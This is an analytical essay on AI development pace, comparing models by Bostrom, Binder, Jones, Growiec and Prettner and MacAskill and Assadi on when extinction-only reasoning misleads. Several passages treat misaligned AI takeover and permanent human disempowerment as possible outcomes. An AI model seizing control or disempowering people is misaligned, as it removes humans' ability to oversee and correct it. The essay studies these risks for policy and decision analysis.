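# How Counting Only Extinction Changes Conclusions about the Pace of AI Development

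## What the pace question is and which outcomes an answer can count

The pace of AI development is the rate at which companies and governments build more capable AI systems. Most of the debate about it concerns the move to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do, and from there to superintelligence, which would far outperform people at nearly all of it. Pacing means deliberately slowing, pausing or capping the advance of capabilities. Proposals differ enormously in scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly doom humanity, want a global ban on advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disagrees. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he finds that for people alive today, a brief pause just before full deployment would often be enough.

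Suppose governments could make the most advanced AI development take two years longer, and must decide whether to do so. The delay could reduce transition risk, the one-off danger of moving to a more capable level of AI, because researchers could spend the two years making the step safer. But it would also prolong exposure to background hazard, the danger that accumulates with each year of waiting, from ageing, war, pandemics or technology already in use. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 a day, or about 124 million over two years. Better medicine might have saved some of these people.

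The answer depends on the size of those two dangers and on which futures the person calculating it distinguishes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the delay would lower the chance of human extinction from 10% to 8%, but that enforcing it would take so much central authority that the chance of a permanent world tyranny that humanity survives would rise from 5% to 12%. Someone who counts only extinction sees a gain of two percentage points and favors the delay. Someone who thinks the tyranny is about as bad as extinction sees the combined chance of disaster rise from 15% to 20% and opposes it. If instead the two years gave legislatures time to put checks on whoever controls the systems, and the chance of tyranny fell from 5% to 1%, the delay would lower the combined chance of disaster by six points, three times the reduction in extinction risk alone. Leaving out tyranny therefore makes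 the delay look too good in the first case and not good enough in the second.

### Four meanings of "pace"

"Two years longer" also doesn't specify what takes longer. The plainest reading is that advanced AI arrives two years later. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, treat the arrival date as something policy can change, perhaps through international agreements or caps on computing power. They see the benefit as more time for humanity to deliberate before making irreversible decisions.

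The speed of progress near that date is a separate matter. AGI could arrive in the same year after a decade of steady progress or a sudden leap, and superintelligence could follow within months or only after decades. The expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), whose answers were given long before that year, treated the two separately. It asked respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence had been reached, then estimate how likely far stronger systems were within two years and within thirty years of that point.

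This kind of speed affects who ends up in charge. According to *Toby Ord on where AI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the Oxford philosopher's views, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays roughly a year behind while progress is steady. If progress accelerates sharply because AI systems have begun to improve AI systems, the first laboratory to reach that point could be many effective years ahead. So a postponement that ended in a leap could leave power more unevenly distributed.

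A company can also reach AGI capability quickly and then delay full deployment for a while, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He grants that there may be no single launch day, only a series of partial advances and releases, which would blur the line between building and deploying. During the delay, the owners have a capability that nobody else has, which matters if the outcomes counted include tyranny.

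The effect of a slowdown also depends on who slows down. Ord said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast about *The Precipice* (2020) that if one country holds off, others might go ahead and produce a similar amount of risk, and he advised against spending any effort on slowing technology. (He has since come to think that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence.) If every developer accepts the same two-year delay, advanced AI arrives later, but the order in which developers reach it need not change. If one government slows only its own laboratories, another developer gets there first, and the arrival date may hardly change.

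### The outcomes

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds two faults in defining extinction as the end of the human species. First, humanity will end at some point whatever anyone does, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the disaster must lie in ending early. Second, humans might give way to descendants, or even machines, with the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. She therefore defines the disaster as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. The engineered virus that Bostrom (2002) imagined in *Existential Risks*, highly lethal and slow to show itself, would be an example if it killed everyone. In arguments about the pace of AI, "extinction" usually just means that all humans die.

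An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The standard example without extinction is a totalitarian regime that controls the whole world permanently. MacAskill and Assadi point out that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. It is not necessary because, after an AI takeover (an irreversible loss of human control to AI systems), the AI systems could create a future of almost no value but conserve some humans, much as humans have conserved giant pandas. It is not sufficient because successors like those Greaves describes could fulfil humanity's potential after humans die out. Ord, too, would count digital beings as humanity's "rightful heirs" if they could realise one of the best futures open to us, though he would not count a successor of very little value. For the pace question, it matters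 more that extinction is not necessary, because this brings in bad futures in which people survive.

If an existential catastrophe is defined as permanent, it is hard to identify in practice. Greaves notes that just after a worldwide takeover, an observer could not know whether the regime would last, and so could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had happened. She prefers to define the term by the loss of expected value, as judged in advance. This definition suits a decision about pace, which has to be based on probabilities.

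The same difficulty applies to a recoverable collapse, the breakdown of industrial civilisation worldwide with survivors who can rebuild it. Greaves lists among existential catastrophes a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level, after which advanced technology never returns. If the survivors' descendants did rebuild, the same war would have caused a recoverable collapse. The effective altruism reference entry *Existential catastrophe* warns that people sometimes confuse collapse with existential catastrophe; a collapse is existential only if it is global and irreversible. Bostrom's 2002 paper likewise sets aside "endurable" disasters, which for him include even a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable.

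Lock-in is entry into a state of values, institutions or power that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. *What is lock-in* compares published definitions of the term. One requires only that some property of the world be very likely to persist for a very long time. Another, from the physicist Jess Riedel, requires a single AGI decision-maker with unchanging values at the top of the world order. Riedel's definition would exclude an example that MacAskill and Assadi take seriously, in which several groups divide up the stars, each can defend its share against much stronger attackers, and the first division lasts indefinitely with no one ruling over the whole. The broader definition is more useful here because a change of pace could alter which groups get a share without producing a world ruler. MacAskill and Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction,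 though this is an opinion about an unprecedented event, not a measured frequency.

A locked-in state can be terrible, mediocre or excellent. It is an existential catastrophe if it destroys most of humanity's potential, and a trajectory change if it makes the whole future somewhat better or worse. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is that does not come from preventing or causing an existential catastrophe. For example, when settlement of space begins, groups with better values might hold slightly more of the resources than they would have otherwise, and keep them. The future would then be better for as long as it lasts, even though nobody had averted a disaster. Greaves also discusses the "existential eucatastrophe", a term Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt coined for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. A pace of AI development that brought such an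 event nearer, or ruled it out, would matter a great deal even if the chance of extinction did not change.

### How the list grew

According to MacAskill and Assadi, fears of nuclear winter in the late twentieth century first drew scientists and philosophers to the risk of human extinction in general. Bostrom widened the subject in 2002 by defining an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such disasters into four classes. Bangs are fairly sudden extinctions. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into the more advanced forms he calls posthuman. In a shriek, it reaches a posthuman form, but only within an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably drifts away from the things people value.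 The last three can happen without intelligent life dying out, so Bostrom's concern was not limited to extinction.

In 2013 he restated the definition and Maxipok, a rule of thumb from the 2002 paper: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, introduced the idea to general readers with a shorter list: extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation stays intact but has little or no value. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed review, likewise treats existential risk as closely related to extinction risk but distinct from it.

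The move to trajectory changes began before Ord's book. Bostrom had put existential risk first because the future could be enormous. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that the same reason supports any change that makes the future permanently better, and that small improvements might in principle be worth more than reducing existential risk. In a reply that MacAskill and Assadi quote, Bostrom agreed that the concept of existential risk becomes less useful if the likely futures vary continuously in quality. But he called extinction "quite dichotomous" and raised the possibility that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time. Thirteen years later, MacAskill and Assadi rejected Maxipok and proposed avoiding bad lock-ins and improving whichever ones occur.

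### Two restrictions that are easy to confuse

An extinction-only analysis treats human extinction as the only outcome to avoid and all futures in which humanity survives as equally good. A wider analysis counts every existential catastrophe, including tyranny and collapse without recovery, and treats all other futures as equally good. Critics often accuse authors of counting only extinction when those authors are counting all existential catastrophes and nothing else.

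| Future | Counting extinction only | Counting every existential catastrophe, and nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| All humans die early, with no worthy successors | A loss | A loss |
| AI takeover, some people kept alive, almost no value | Same as any survival | A loss |
| Permanent global tyranny | Same as any survival | A loss |
| Collapse, no recovery | Same as any survival | A loss |
| Collapse, then recovery | Same as any survival | Same as any other OK outcome |
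| Future permanently a tenth worse | Same as any survival | Same as any other OK outcome |

Bostrom belongs in the right-hand column because of his taxonomy, and Ord because of his dystopias. Most of the people they influenced seem to belong there too. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) describes the prevailing approach as trying to avoid futures of roughly zero value, whether these come from extinction or from misaligned AI takeover. The objection that such people have forgotten about tyranny therefore doesn't apply to them. A better objection is that they leave out the last two rows of the table, except where a collapse or a modest decline makes a later catastrophe more likely.

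The vocabulary is partly to blame, because "existential" suggests that the issue is whether humanity exists. Greaves has some sympathy with people who would prefer another word for the broad concept. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, the first forum post in a series on disasters short of extinction, Arepo (2022) goes further and criticises the standard terms for their biases and ambiguities.

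"Extinction" can mean the end of human-originating civilisation rather than the death of every human. MacAskill and Assadi describe a principle, Max-PS, that seeks only the survival of that civilisation. Under Max-PS, an AI takeover that killed every human would not count as extinction, because the machines would carry on a civilisation that humans had started. An analyst who counts only extinction must therefore say which meaning they intend.

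There is a serious argument for ignoring differences among futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise it as an objection to their own view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). On this argument, an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what people intend, can solve the problems other than alignment, and a catastrophically misaligned one would make preparation for them useless, so alignment is the only thing to work on now. Someone who accepts this has a reason to compare paces of AI development only by the chance of catastrophe. The argument is much weaker if the people who control an aligned system can use it to make their own position permanent, since they may not want the other problems solved.

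Both restrictions therefore depend on the assumption that pace cannot change K, MacAskill and Assadi's symbol for the expected value of the future if the catastrophe in question does not happen. The two restrictions differ over which catastrophe that is. The assumption could matter a great deal. MacAskill suggests, as figures close to his own views, a more than 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century and a surviving future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, raising the 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

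Some calculations do count only extinction, but an author's definitions don't reliably predict which ones. Bostrom did more than anyone to establish the broad concept of existential risk, yet the only catastrophe in his 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence is "immediate universal death". He chose it for a limited purpose, to estimate what timing would serve people now alive, and left the interests of possible future generations for later work. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that any judgement about which timeline is best all things considered would have to include other important factors.

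## How analyses with a single catastrophe choose a speed

Bostrom has twice weighed the losses from delaying powerful technology against the chance of a catastrophe, and he reached nearly opposite conclusions. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live if humanity spread through space. Each year of delay leaves unused resources that could have supported some of those lives, but this loss is small compared with losing the whole of a very long future to a catastrophe, so the comparison favors caution over haste.

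If the future could last a billion years and every year were equally valuable, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total value. Raising extinction risk by one percentage point would lose a hundredth in expectation, as much as ten million years of delay. A ten-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one in a hundred million. Bostrom later summarized the 2003 result more generally, saying that from an impersonal perspective, which gives weight to all possible future generations, even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk.

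In his 2026 paper, he considers only people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. Delay is very bad for these people because most of them will die within a few decades if medicine stays roughly as it is.

### Launch dates for people alive today

The simplest of the 2026 models offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, Bostrom assumes, the average person has 40 years left (a world life expectancy of about 73, less a median age of a little over 30, rounded). After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch, with probability x, kills everyone at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

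(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if x is below about 97%.

The 97% threshold comes almost entirely from the assumption about medicine. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good. The threshold also applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching, so it doesn't imply that anyone should launch at a 97% risk if the risk would be lower next year.

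In the next model the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. Meanwhile the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year (one in 40). Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of missing a launch that would have gone well. Write m₀ for yearly mortality before the launch, m₁ for yearly mortality after a successful one, and r for the continuous rate at which the risk declines. The waiting should end once the remaining risk has fallen to

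(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 19%. It doesn't depend on the starting risk, which affects only the length of the wait. The wait is eight months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If the risk starts below 19%, the best date is today.

Very fast safety progress favors an early launch because the risk soon becomes small, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little while people go on dying. The longest waits are best only when progress is moderate and the starting risk is high.

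Bostrom then adds considerations one at a time. The table gives the best wait for a starting risk of 50%, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
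| Life after launch twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years worth less the more one has | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting the future lengthens the wait before launch because it reduces the value of distant centuries but hardly changes the weight given to the danger of dying soon. A better life after launch shortens the wait. If the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, since impatient people want the better life to start sooner. These choices move the launch date by a few years if safety progress is 10% a year or more, but at 1% a year they make the difference between launching today and waiting three decades. Bostrom tries rates from zero to 99% and does not estimate the real one.

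A more elaborate model divides the wait before deployment into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until someone is technically able to deploy AGI, and phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. Safety researchers can study only weaker precursors in phase 1, but in phase 2 they can probe the system itself under controlled conditions, or even use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at the start of phase 2, followed by diminishing returns.

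In one scenario AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The rate of decline then jumps to 70% a year for the first three or four months and 25% for the year after that, before dropping back to 5% and eventually 2%. The best pause lasts about nine months if a launch today would carry a 20% risk, 1.3 years if the risk would be 50%, and five years if it would be 95%. If the decision-maker could also shorten the wait for AGI (phase 1), the best plan at 20% or 50% would be to skip that phase, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of the default date. At 80%, shortening phase 1 no longer helps.

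The advice to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly comes from this model, and it depends heavily on the burst in safety research once the system is finished. If having the finished system did not speed up that research, there would be no reason to arrive early and wait. Bostrom also thinks phase 1 may be harder to change than phase 2, because it depends on technical difficulty and competitive investment.

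Testing can make the launch date depend on what researchers learn. In Bostrom's version with tests, decision-makers don't know the initial risk, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another, and it raises the expected benefit somewhat in all eight scenarios he tries. The gain depends on decision-makers' willingness to act on a bad result.

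People also differ in what they stand to lose, so the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. A policy that gave priority to the worst-off would bring the launch date earlier.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can simply set the timing of AI, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If a practical recommendation is needed, he suggests moving quickly toward advanced AI and then slowing down in the final stage.

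### Whose losses count

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) asked the same question about humanity's survival rather than the lifespans of living people. To reach a good future in this model, humanity has to survive until AGI is launched, and the launch has to go well. Waiting makes a safe launch more likely but gives other dangers more time to cause extinction first. Delay therefore raises the chance of a good future as long as each year of waiting increases the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than it reduces the chance of surviving until the launch.

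For example, if a year's research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 91%, a relative gain of 1.1%, waiting is right if the background risk of extinction is below 1.1% a year. Later, when a year's research would raise the chance only from 99% to 99.1%, the relative gain is about 0.1%, and a background risk of 0.1% a year is enough to end the wait.

Under this rule, a government that fears a nuclear attack should launch sooner than a planner acting for humanity, because the government will care about its own survival and its background hazard is higher than humanity's. If AI risk falls by a tenth each year, a government with a hazard of 1% a year should launch once the risk is down to about 9%, whereas the planner, with a hazard of 0.1%, should wait until it is about 1%. If someone publishes a safety technique that cuts the risk from 15% to 8%, the government will launch immediately,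 years before humanity would want it to. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

Binder's rule and the Bostrom model of falling risk have almost the same mathematical form. They differ mainly in the loss they assign to a year of waiting, and this difference is enough to change the advice from haste to delay. The next table applies the same reasoning to three such losses, starting each time from a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

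| Cost of one more year of waiting | Remaining risk at the best launch date | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| A 2.5% chance that a living person dies | 19% | 9 years |
| A 0.1% chance that humanity dies out | 1% | 38 years |
| A billionth of the future's value, with no other danger | About one in 100 million | About 170 years |

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the attention Bostrom gave to the first of these rows. Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves great moral weight, and Häggström was shocked to see him calculate for existing people alone. He calls the sentence that leaves future generations for later work a "deniability clause". Häggström says it allows Bostrom to disown the reckless conclusion as merely the output of a calculation, when Bostrom ought to take responsibility for what he chooses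 to publish first.

Two of Häggström's points would apply even if only existing people counted. First, he objects that the models measure people's well-being but leave out most of their preferences. He cares about future generations, for example, and he expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. Second, he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds nothing about this in the paper.

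He also notes that in some cases immediate launch is best even at a 95% risk. This holds only if safety research makes no progress. In the same model, progress of just 0.1% a year makes it best to wait almost 17 years.

The point about preferences is the stronger objection, because even a modest concern for descendants changes the best launch date by many years. In the model that counts only length of life, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, life expectancy is highest, at about 774 years, if the launch comes after nine years. The risk is then still 32%. If people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years, which would halve the extinction risk to about 16%.

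Bostrom answered similar complaints from critics on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, and that if ethics is complicated it makes sense to study the parts one at a time. One critic compared the perspective to that of someone willing to kill others to live longer. Bostrom replied that real governments take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about existing people in other countries, and that his papers on future generations were further still from how governments decide. He answered the complaint that he had given the patient no say in the surgery by pointing out that a patient who makes the final decision can still want an analysis of the odds. He conceded that a wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had not carried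 out.

These replies are a good defence of doing the calculation, but they give little reason to use its dates to guide policy. The slogan encourages that use, which is hard to reconcile with the replies.

### Danger that comes from speed itself

In the models so far, development uses only time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, look at technological progress as a whole and distinguish two sources of danger. One is having a technology. Once many people can engineer pathogens, for instance, every year carries some risk until detection and vaccines catch up. The other is developing a technology, as when an experiment might go catastrophically wrong.

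Faster progress can reduce the risk that builds up with each year spent in a dangerous stage. Suppose such a stage carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe a year, lasts 50 years and is followed by a safe one. The total risk is about 9.5%. At twice the speed, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 4.9%, although the danger begins sooner. If no later stage is ever safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed. It is also certain if technology is frozen inside a dangerous stage, because the yearly risk, even if small, then continues forever.

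For danger that comes from development, the total risk depends on how strongly the yearly risk responds to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly risk proportional to speed raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk and halves the number of years development takes, so the total stays the same. If ζ is 2, the yearly risk quadruples and the total doubles. If ζ is below 1, the total falls. Stopping altogether is safest for this kind of danger, because the later experiments then never happen.

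If safety research needs calendar time, as Binder and Bostrom both assume, then each step of AI development is riskier when rushed. This corresponds to a ζ above 1, where slowing down reduces the total risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue for speed based on the effects of wealth. Richer societies benefit less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a sensible policymaker there sacrifices more for safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Faster growth would then bring the safer period sooner. They conclude that people who care only about long-run survival should often welcome technological advances despite the short-term hazards.

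Trammell and Aschenbrenner's caveats matter a great deal for AI. Their argument assumes that policy responds well to the danger. It does not count against strict regulation, since growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation forward. It also applies only to speeding up everything at once. They give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. The total danger can then go from finite to infinite, which makes eventual catastrophe certain. Speeding up AI alone would be closer to this counterexample than to speeding up everything, unless faster AI sped up protective work by as much.

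### How much extinction risk growth can justify

Economists have also asked how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for much faster economic growth. The answer depends on risk aversion, which here means how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that boosts growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. For example, suppose that AI brings 10% growth and a 1% extinction risk each year, and that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Running the AI for another year then has an expected loss equal to 6% of consumption and a gain of 10%, so it is worth running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

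How soon the planner stops the AI depends on risk aversion. A coefficient of 1 is moderate and means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. In that case, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, until consumption has risen about 55-fold, and accepts a total extinction risk of about 33%. With a coefficient of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is about 4%.

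Bostrom points to a second finding by Jones, that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also lowers mortality. This makes sense because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. It also helps explain why Bostrom's own thresholds are so high, since the benefits he weighs against the risk are mostly extra years of life.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a future under human control, where the economy grows 1.75% a year, with one where AI systems have taken over and it grows roughly as fast as computing hardware, historically 20–30% a year. They argue that growth this fast requires a takeover, because human decisions would otherwise slow the economy down. Their probability of doom is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, takes over and either has the wrong goals from the start or fails to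 correct them later. If each of these four uncertainties is set at 50%, this probability is 19%.

They try coefficients of risk aversion from 0.7 to 2. Above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however wealthy people become. Suppose that people now consume ten times what they need to survive, and that AI would permanently raise this to a thousand times but might kill everyone first. By their formula, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 86% with a coefficient of 0.7, 67% with 1, 29% with 1.5 and 10% with 2. With a coefficient of 2, even unlimited wealth would not justify a chance above 10%.

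Most empirical estimates are above 1, and on that basis Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might prefer not to build such AI at all. They caution, however, that the number describes how individuals spread their consumption over time, and nobody knows whether it also describes how willing humanity should be to risk extinction. They also suspect that the few people who will decide are much less averse to risk than everyone else.

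### What every survivor receives

Each of these analyses separates survival from catastrophe and then, at some point, stops distinguishing among the ways of surviving.

| Analysis | What counts as the catastrophe | What survival brings |
|---|---|---|
| "Astronomical Waste" | Existential catastrophe | A vast inhabited future that begins sooner or later |
| Bostrom, 2026 | Death of everyone at launch | About 1,400 more years for each person, at one level of quality |
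| Binder | Extinction | A "win-state" in which humanity achieves its full potential |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Extinction, or an equally complete loss of human welfare | "A long and flourishing future" |
| Jones | Extinction | A level of consumption fixed by how long the AI runs |
| Growiec and Prettner | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | One assumed path of total consumption for each scenario |

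A remark near the end of Bostrom's 2026 paper shows the effect most clearly. His 97% is the tolerable probability of extinction, and he says the tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence could be even higher, plausibly 100%, because it is far from certain that such a system would kill everyone. This follows only if the survivors of a misaligned launch also get something like the long, healthy lives of people after a successful one. If they lived under machine rule for only the 40 years they would normally have left, a launch certain to be misaligned could only lower life expectancy.

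He also notes that the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 30% chance that everyone dies then has the same value as the certain death of 30% of people. Both have the same effect on the average life expectancy of people now alive, but in the second case billions of people survive and can rebuild and have descendants.

Growiec and Prettner come closest to counting more than extinction, since they put permanent disempowerment by AI in the same category. They also warn that even an AI with broadly human goals could leave many people badly off. But they calculate welfare from humanity's total consumption, so a world where everyone shares the wealth has the same value as one where a handful of people own it. They leave out deliberate misuse of AI. The speed of development does not affect who controls the surviving civilisation, or what its rulers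 value, in any of the six analyses.

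## When surviving futures differ in value: the condition for a reversal

An analysis can allow some survivors to fare better than others if it tracks two quantities: P, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe, and K, the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. If the catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the future as a whole has an expected value of P × K, and a change in the pace of AI can alter either factor. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action x, compared with a baseline b, into two parts:

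change in expected value = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first part, which they call existential impact, comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, trajectory impact, comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Their baseline is an action that wastes the time or money someone controls. For a decision about pace, the natural baseline is the speed at which AI would advance without the policy.

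MacAskill and Assadi apply the formula to existential catastrophes, so their K leaves out futures ruined by tyranny or irreversible collapse. The formula works equally well with extinction as the only catastrophe, but K must then cover every future in which people survive. In the invented example, delay lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 8% and raises the chance of permanent tyranny from 5% to 12%. Here tyranny has a value of 0 and every other surviving future has a value of 1.

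| | Catastrophe means extinction | Catastrophe means extinction or tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| P, without and with the delay | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.85, 0.80 |
| K, without and with the delay | 0.944, 0.870 | 1, 1 |
| Existential impact | +0.019 | −0.05 |
| Trajectory impact | −0.069 | 0 |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The total is the same because the narrower definition only moves the harm of tyranny from one part of the sum to the other. The mistake is to count extinction alone and then consider only existential impact, which here makes a loss of 0.05 look like a gain of 0.019.

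### How far K can fall

When extinction is the only catastrophe, K is a weighted average:

K = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Each p is the probability of one kind of future, given that humanity survives. Each v is the value of that future on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The figures below are invented and give a K of 0.50.

| Future, if humanity survives | Probability | Value | Contribution to K |
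|---|---|---|---|
| Power stays widely shared | 60% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| A small group holds entrenched power | 25% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Permanent tyranny, or collapse without recovery | 15% | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose a slowdown would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 7%. Without it, the future is worth 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. With it, the future is worth 0.465 if K stays the same. But the slowdown does more harm than good if Px × Kx is less than Pb × Kb, that is, if

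Kx < Kb × Pb / Px.

Here the threshold is 0.50 × 0.90 / 0.93, or about 0.484, so a 3.2% fall in K would cancel the benefit of the lower extinction risk. This would happen if three percentage points of probability moved from the first row of the table to the second, or if just over two points moved from the first row to the third. It would also happen if the probabilities stayed the same but the value of the first row fell from 0.75 to 0.72.

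If the slowdown instead raised K to 0.55, the total gain would be 0.0615, with only 0.015 of it from survival. Someone who counted only extinction would choose the right policy but miss three quarters of the benefit. If the slowdown also reduced value by 0.03 in other ways, they would wrongly reject it.

The same inequality applies to a policy of going faster. Acceleration that raised the risk of extinction from 10% to 13% would still be worthwhile if it also raised K by more than 3.4%.

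The tolerable percentage fall in K is (Px − Pb)/Px, which doesn't depend on K. People who disagree about whether the future will be excellent or mediocre can therefore agree that the tolerable fall for this slowdown is 3.2%. They will disagree about how easily K could fall that much, because a drop of one percentage point is 2% of a K of 50% but 20% of a K of 5%.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to MacAskill's *Better Futures* essay series, uses nearly the same formula to compare the two kinds of change. Raising K by one point does P/K times as much good as raising P by one point. Across the estimates Forethought finds reasonable, P/K ranges from 1.3 (P at 65%, K at 50%) to 99 (P at 99%, K at 1%).

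A low K need not mean a bleak future. Forethought sets 100% at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, which could be unimaginably good. In *Better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two parts of the series with MacAskill, says that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could still be wildly better than the world today.

Forethought also guesses that K is 10 to 100 times harder to improve than P. This matters more to a donor choosing what to fund than to a government choosing a pace for AI, because the pace may change K whether or not anyone intends it to. The government needs to predict whether K would rise or fall.

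If the evidence gives no indication of whether a slowdown would raise or lower K, the extinction-only verdict stands. Someone who thinks a slowdown is equally likely to raise K by 5% or lower it by 5% expects no change on average, so the verdict depends only on P. But the effect of a slowdown on P may be unclear too. One reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the MacAskill and Assadi paper, complained that nobody knows whether slowing AI lowers existential risk or whether it would be safer to keep going and solve alignment before less careful developers build something dangerous.

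K can also fall without the policy harming anyone. Forethought imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and survivors achieve 19% of the best feasible value. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and survivors achieve only 1%. If someone averts a catastrophe that was about to happen, there is therefore a 95% chance that the world they saved is badly run, and its future's expected value is 1.9% of the best feasible value.

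Suppose a policy removes all the risk in this example and changes nothing else. P rises from 0.80 to 1, but K falls from 0.12 to 0.10 because the survivors now include more of the badly run worlds. The total gain is 0.004, whereas existential impact alone is 0.024. Looking only at survival exaggerates the benefit about sixfold, but it still gives the right recommendation, since saving a future of any positive value is a gain. The recommendation reverses only if the policy damages futures that would have survived anyway or saves futures that are worse than extinction.

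Forethought acknowledges that rescued futures could also be better than average. For instance, if far more efficient AI algorithms are possible, the danger of takeover is greater, but a surviving civilisation could also do more good with its computers. Forethought finds this argument weaker, though debatable.

### When to stop waiting

The same reasoning gives a rule for timing. Let P now be the chance that launching advanced AI does not cause extinction, and let c be the proportional cost of a year's delay, including the background hazard. If P′ and K′ are the yearly changes in P and K, waiting remains worthwhile as long as

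P′/P + K′/K > c.

An extinction-only analysis sets K′ to zero. The table shows how much this matters by adding a steady change in K to the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the loss from delay is 0.1% a year. In that example, the best wait for a planner acting for humanity was 38 years.

| Yearly change in K during the wait | Remaining risk at the best launch date | Best wait |
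|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1% | 9.5% | 16 years |
| Falls by 0.5% | 5.4% | 21 years |
| No change | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Rises by 0.05% | 0.5% | 44 years |
| Rises by 0.1% or more | None | No end while the rise continues |

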